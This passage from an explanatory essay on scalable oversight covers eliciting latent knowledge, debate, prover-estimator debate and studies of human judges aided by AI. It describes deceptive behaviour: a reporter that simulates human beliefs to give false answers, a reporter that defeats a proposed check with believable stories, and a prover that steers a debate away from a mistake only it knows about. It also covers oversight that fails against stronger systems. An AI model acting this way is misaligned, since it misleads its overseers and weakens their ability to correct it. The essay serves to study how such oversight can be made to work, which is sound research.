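*Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), explains why it is difficult to train an AI system to answer truthfully. A developer therefore may not be able to rely on asking the system what happened instead of modelling evaluators.

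They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after a complicated series of actions. If the actions include tampering with the camera, the predictor must take this into account to get the picture right. The developer adds another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and trains it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

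- The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own representation of the world and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever a person can tell what happened. If someone has stolen the diamond and the camera shows a convincing fake, then asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Any mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. The evaluator labels the long wrong proof "correct", so the human simulator gets full marks and the direct translator loses some.

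Better labels do not remove the problem. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and a human operator deliberately exploits number 9. An observer with the complete list of actions thinks of numbers 7, 12 and 90, checks them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong in training, but a reporter that imitates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred, will get it right. This second reporter will still fail if the AI system later uses a weakness that no person would understand.

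A developer can therefore use an accurate model of the evaluator to discover that a score of 6 came from a mistaken belief, and correct for that. But a reporter can use the same model to give the mistaken belief as its answer, and a system that searches for behaviour people will approve of can use it to find wrong proofs that will pass as correct.

Christiano and colleagues considered favouring simpler reporters during training. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a rule for each human concept. But if the predictor's representation is very large and unlike ours, the translation rules may be more complicated than the model of a person. A ready-made model of the evaluator would also favour the human simulator, which could use that model instead of building its own. The developer could keep the evaluator model separate and use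 it only to correct scores. This may give little protection in Lang and Forré's scheme, where the simulated evaluator can be the capable model with an extra instruction. The capable model may then already have everything it needs to imitate people.

Other ways to favour the direct translator have been hard to find. One proposal discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on what people would see. A reporter could defeat this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable.

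Lang and Forré's proposal similarly assumes that the weights, which come from the simulated evaluator's features, still mean the same thing when the developer applies them to the capable model's features. The developer can check this with people only on cases that people judge correctly. On those cases, a feature that tracks whether a proof is correct gives the same results as one that tracks whether people would think it is correct.

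### Where the beliefs come from

All these models need the evaluator's beliefs as an input. Lang and Forré's function can record that the evaluator believes the long proof is correct and the short one is wrong, but not why, so it cannot predict what the evaluator will believe about a new proof. The simulated evaluator is meant to make such predictions by imitating the evaluator.

Counting steps would give an explicit rule. Suppose the mistake in the short proof takes 2 steps to find and the one in the long proof takes 40. The evaluator takes at most 10 steps and assumes that a tidy proof is correct unless it finds a mistake. This rule reproduces the beliefs in the table. It also predicts that the evaluator will catch a mistake 9 steps away and miss one 12 steps away, which the developer can test. If the developer does not know the evaluator's step limit, they can estimate it from the evaluator's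 answers and include the remaining uncertainty in the believed features.

The time allowed matters for the same reason. If the evaluator has an hour instead of ten minutes and can take 50 steps, its score for the long wrong proof will fall from 6 to 1. A function that assigns one set of beliefs to each observation cannot produce both scores. The developer can include the time allowed in the observation, but without a theory of how beliefs change with time, this only adds more entries to fill in.

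Two evaluators who each take 10 steps may also disagree because they check the lines in different orders or, like Ann and Carl, forget different things. A question on the rating form, such as whether line 7 is valid, may change the beliefs the form is supposed to measure.

If the developer tries to learn both the evaluator's beliefs and values from the scores, a score of 6 for the long wrong proof has two explanations, as Ann's leaving home at her usual time did. The evaluator may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it and not cared. The developer could find out which by pointing out the mistake and asking for a new score, but only if the developer already knows where the mistake is.

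## Can an evaluator who follows every step be trusted with the conclusion?

An evaluator may reasonably accept each step of a long argument and still doubt its conclusion, because small doubts about the steps add up. An AI system can help by pointing out the step most likely to be wrong, but only if it can find that step. In two experiments reported in 2025, people who checked an AI system's answers were right no more often than if they had accepted every answer.

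### Small doubts add up

Suppose an evaluator reads a proof of 100 steps and is 99% sure of each one. If the steps are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all of them are right is

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The evaluator should think that the proof probably contains a mistake, even though no particular step is likely to be wrong. Long arguments need very reliable steps:

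| Number of steps | Chance that all are right if each is 99% likely | Chance that all are right if each is 99.9% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The result is different if the steps are not independent. If the evaluator's only doubt is whether they have understood the notation, the steps are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that all of them are right is also 99%. If the evaluator knows that exactly one step is wrong but has no idea which, each step is still 99% likely to be right, but the chance that all of them are right is zero.

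A flawed proof can also have a true conclusion. If the evaluator thinks the theorem has a 50% chance of being true when the proof fails, the theorem's overall probability is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.68.

A modeller might record that an evaluator believes every step they are 99% sure of. If the modeller also assumes that anyone who believes two sentences believes their conjunction, the evaluator will seem to believe the whole proof, much as the collapse result turns easy inferences into logical omniscience. Evaluators can make the same mistake about themselves and give a proof a high score because no step looked wrong. A developer who wants to know how much an evaluator trusts the conclusion has to ask about it separately.

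Evaluators also make mistakes when checking steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check would pass a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If each rate is at most 5%, a false claim gets through at most 10% of the time.

### Debate before a judge with limited time

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to evaluate long arguments without checking every step. Two AI systems debate the answer, and a human judge decides one narrow point on which they disagree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a system that has written a large change to a program:

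1. A reviewing system says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding system works through the function line by line to defend the value.
3. The reviewer picks one line, which uses a software library, and says that the library does not behave as the coding system claims.
4. The coding system cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program will run with a different version of the library.
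6. The judge checks which version it is.

The judge's decision determines which system gets the reward in training. The judge needs to be right about the library version but doesn't need to understand the rest of the program. More generally, debate assumes that a person can correctly judge a claim once the systems have broken it down far enough.

It also assumes that the reviewer would have found a serious mistake if there were one. If the coding system is right about the library, the judge has verified only that point. To trust the rest of the program, the judge must infer that it is sound from the reviewer's failure to raise a better objection. As with the three wise men, that inference can be wrong if the silent party could not work out the answer.

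Irving and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the original proposal by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. They proved that a polynomial-time judge could then decide any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems, with people as the debaters and judges. They found that both debaters might know an argument's conclusion was false even though neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

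Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Suppose one debater argues that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The other debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Dividing the ranges further does not help the judge, because nearly all the smaller ranges contain no factors.

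Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater can offer a proof that the fast test works, and the judge may be able to see that finding a mistake in that proof would be much easier than finding a factor. In their physics debates, the judge had no such clue, since almost all the steps in a flawed argument were correct, as were all the steps the judge checked in a sound one.

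A few successful checks are therefore weak evidence. Suppose a judge thinks that an argument of 100 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one mistake. The judge checks 10 steps at random, makes no errors and finds nothing wrong. The probability that the argument is sound rises only to

> 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

After 50 successful checks it is 0.67.

Honest arguments can also require too much of the judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. Among the claims they had fully broken down, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

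They concluded that debate can establish a conclusion only if the argument is short enough for someone to find a single mistake, or robust enough to still hold despite a few. Many well-founded beliefs have no argument of either kind. An expert may be rightly 90% confident because of long experience, but unable to give reasons that a layperson could check one by one.

An earlier debate method by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this problem by requiring the AI system to write out the whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even a short computation by an AI system can be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

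### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proposed a method in which the opposing system does not have to find the mistake. The prover defends an answer, and the opposing system, called the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
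3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A fixed rule uses these probabilities to work out how likely the claim is. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
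6. When the remaining claim is simple enough, a person judges whether it is true. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from this judgement, and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds count for more, and the prover gets a small initial reward that depends on how probable the estimator thought its answer was. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's shorter account of an earlier version, the judge does the check in step 4.

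Suppose a program has five parts and one contains a bug, but neither system knows which. In ordinary debate, the reviewer has to choose a part to attack and will be right only one time in five. The estimator can instead say that exactly one part is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each part then has a 0.8 probability of working, and the whole program has a probability of zero. (If the five parts were independent, it would be 0.33.)

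The prover picks a part at random and says that 0.8 is too low. If the part works, the prover gains 0.2, and if it doesn't, the prover loses 0.8. On average it gains

> 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The prover can profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the bug is.

### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always earn a certain average reward if its argument is stable and it can answer all the subclaims correctly. Stability means that small errors about the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the claim they support. It has a numerical measure, ρ:

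> If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of being judged wrongly.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. For this claim ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being misjudged, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being misjudged. In a proof of 100 steps where every step must hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail. This happens when exactly one step is always wrong and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one.

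If the systems break a claim down d times, the honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256. A prover that answers only half the questions correctly can expect less, at most 1/512 plus a margin that the estimator can reduce with more computing power.

Computing power matters because the estimator's work grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and over a billion for ten. The prover must therefore break claims into very few parts.

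Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. When every subclaim must hold, ρ equals q, and qᵈ is the number of simple claims at the end, so the method is no faster than checking those claims at random. If the developer sets a lower ρ to save time, an estimator can defeat a correct proof by casting a little doubt on every step.

Stability is needed only so that true claims win. Even without it, an estimator can stop a prover from profiting by giving wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for those that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

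The main theorem in the original 2025 preprint contained an error caused by its definition of stability. The results above come from a corrected version dated July 2026, which has three additional authors.

### What it leaves unsolved

The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't mean that a judge can tell who is right in any particular debate. Barnes praised the technical work in the 2025 version but said that it did not solve the examples in *Debate update*. That version's stability condition excluded arguments in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct.

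Irving added in the same discussion that the two systems must have similar knowledge. If the prover knows where a mistake is and the estimator doesn't, the prover may be able to steer the debate away from it. Irving also accepted that systematic human bias could undermine the method, for example if people tend to believe claims that sound positive. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

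The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so a developer cannot run it and must hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Guan and Hou made the first attempt in *When Debate Fails* (2026). They trained small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions and used a more capable language model as the judge instead of a human.

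The training failed. The prover hardly changed, its subclaims often had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and say that the result does not refute the theory. Their models may have been too weak. They also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method solves that problem.

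### How well people judge with help from AI

In *Confirmation bias* (2025, presented at AAAI in January 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested simpler kinds of help in two studies. The questions, on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI system was usually right, but not always.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though these participants did better than the others when the model was wrong.

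In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% |
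| Ten people with no help from AI | 73% |

Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of the explanation may have made people more confident in the conclusion.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both began with the same words, and one of the suggested research questions was whether those words meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming this would support GPT-4's explanation without showing which translation was right, because that depended on which of two other words meant "cry".

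The unaided group was small and its results varied widely. Its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while its two worst scored 50% and 58%.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people and a model did better together than either alone. On factual questions, people may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy would give them less of an advantage over models that know more.

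The form of the help matters too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied people checking facts in AI systems' outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

Jain and colleagues also combined separate human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence, which worked better than using either alone. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this hybridization. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 70 claims out of 100 and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the other 30. People get 80% right in both groups. The AI rater alone gets 84.5% right overall, but using people's ratings for the 30 uncertain claims raises this to 90.5%. The people don't see the AI rater's verdicts, so they can't be biased by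 them.

Debate has done better than a single AI adviser in several experiments, but often in a setting that favours debate. In that setting, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right 50% of the time. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, a judge who always trusted the adviser would have been right 75% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers with what they believed before the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), so more than four in ten judgements were still wrong. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 1.0).

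In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check, instead of trying to persuade the judge. This could help with long but sound arguments, though the judge still couldn't check a point that neither system can identify.

Oversight that works on one generation of AI systems may fail on later ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses Elo ratings to estimate how often weaker AI systems can successfully oversee stronger ones. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent would score about 91%. With the same gap between AI systems, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a task about finding hidden weaknesses in code. Both rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger.
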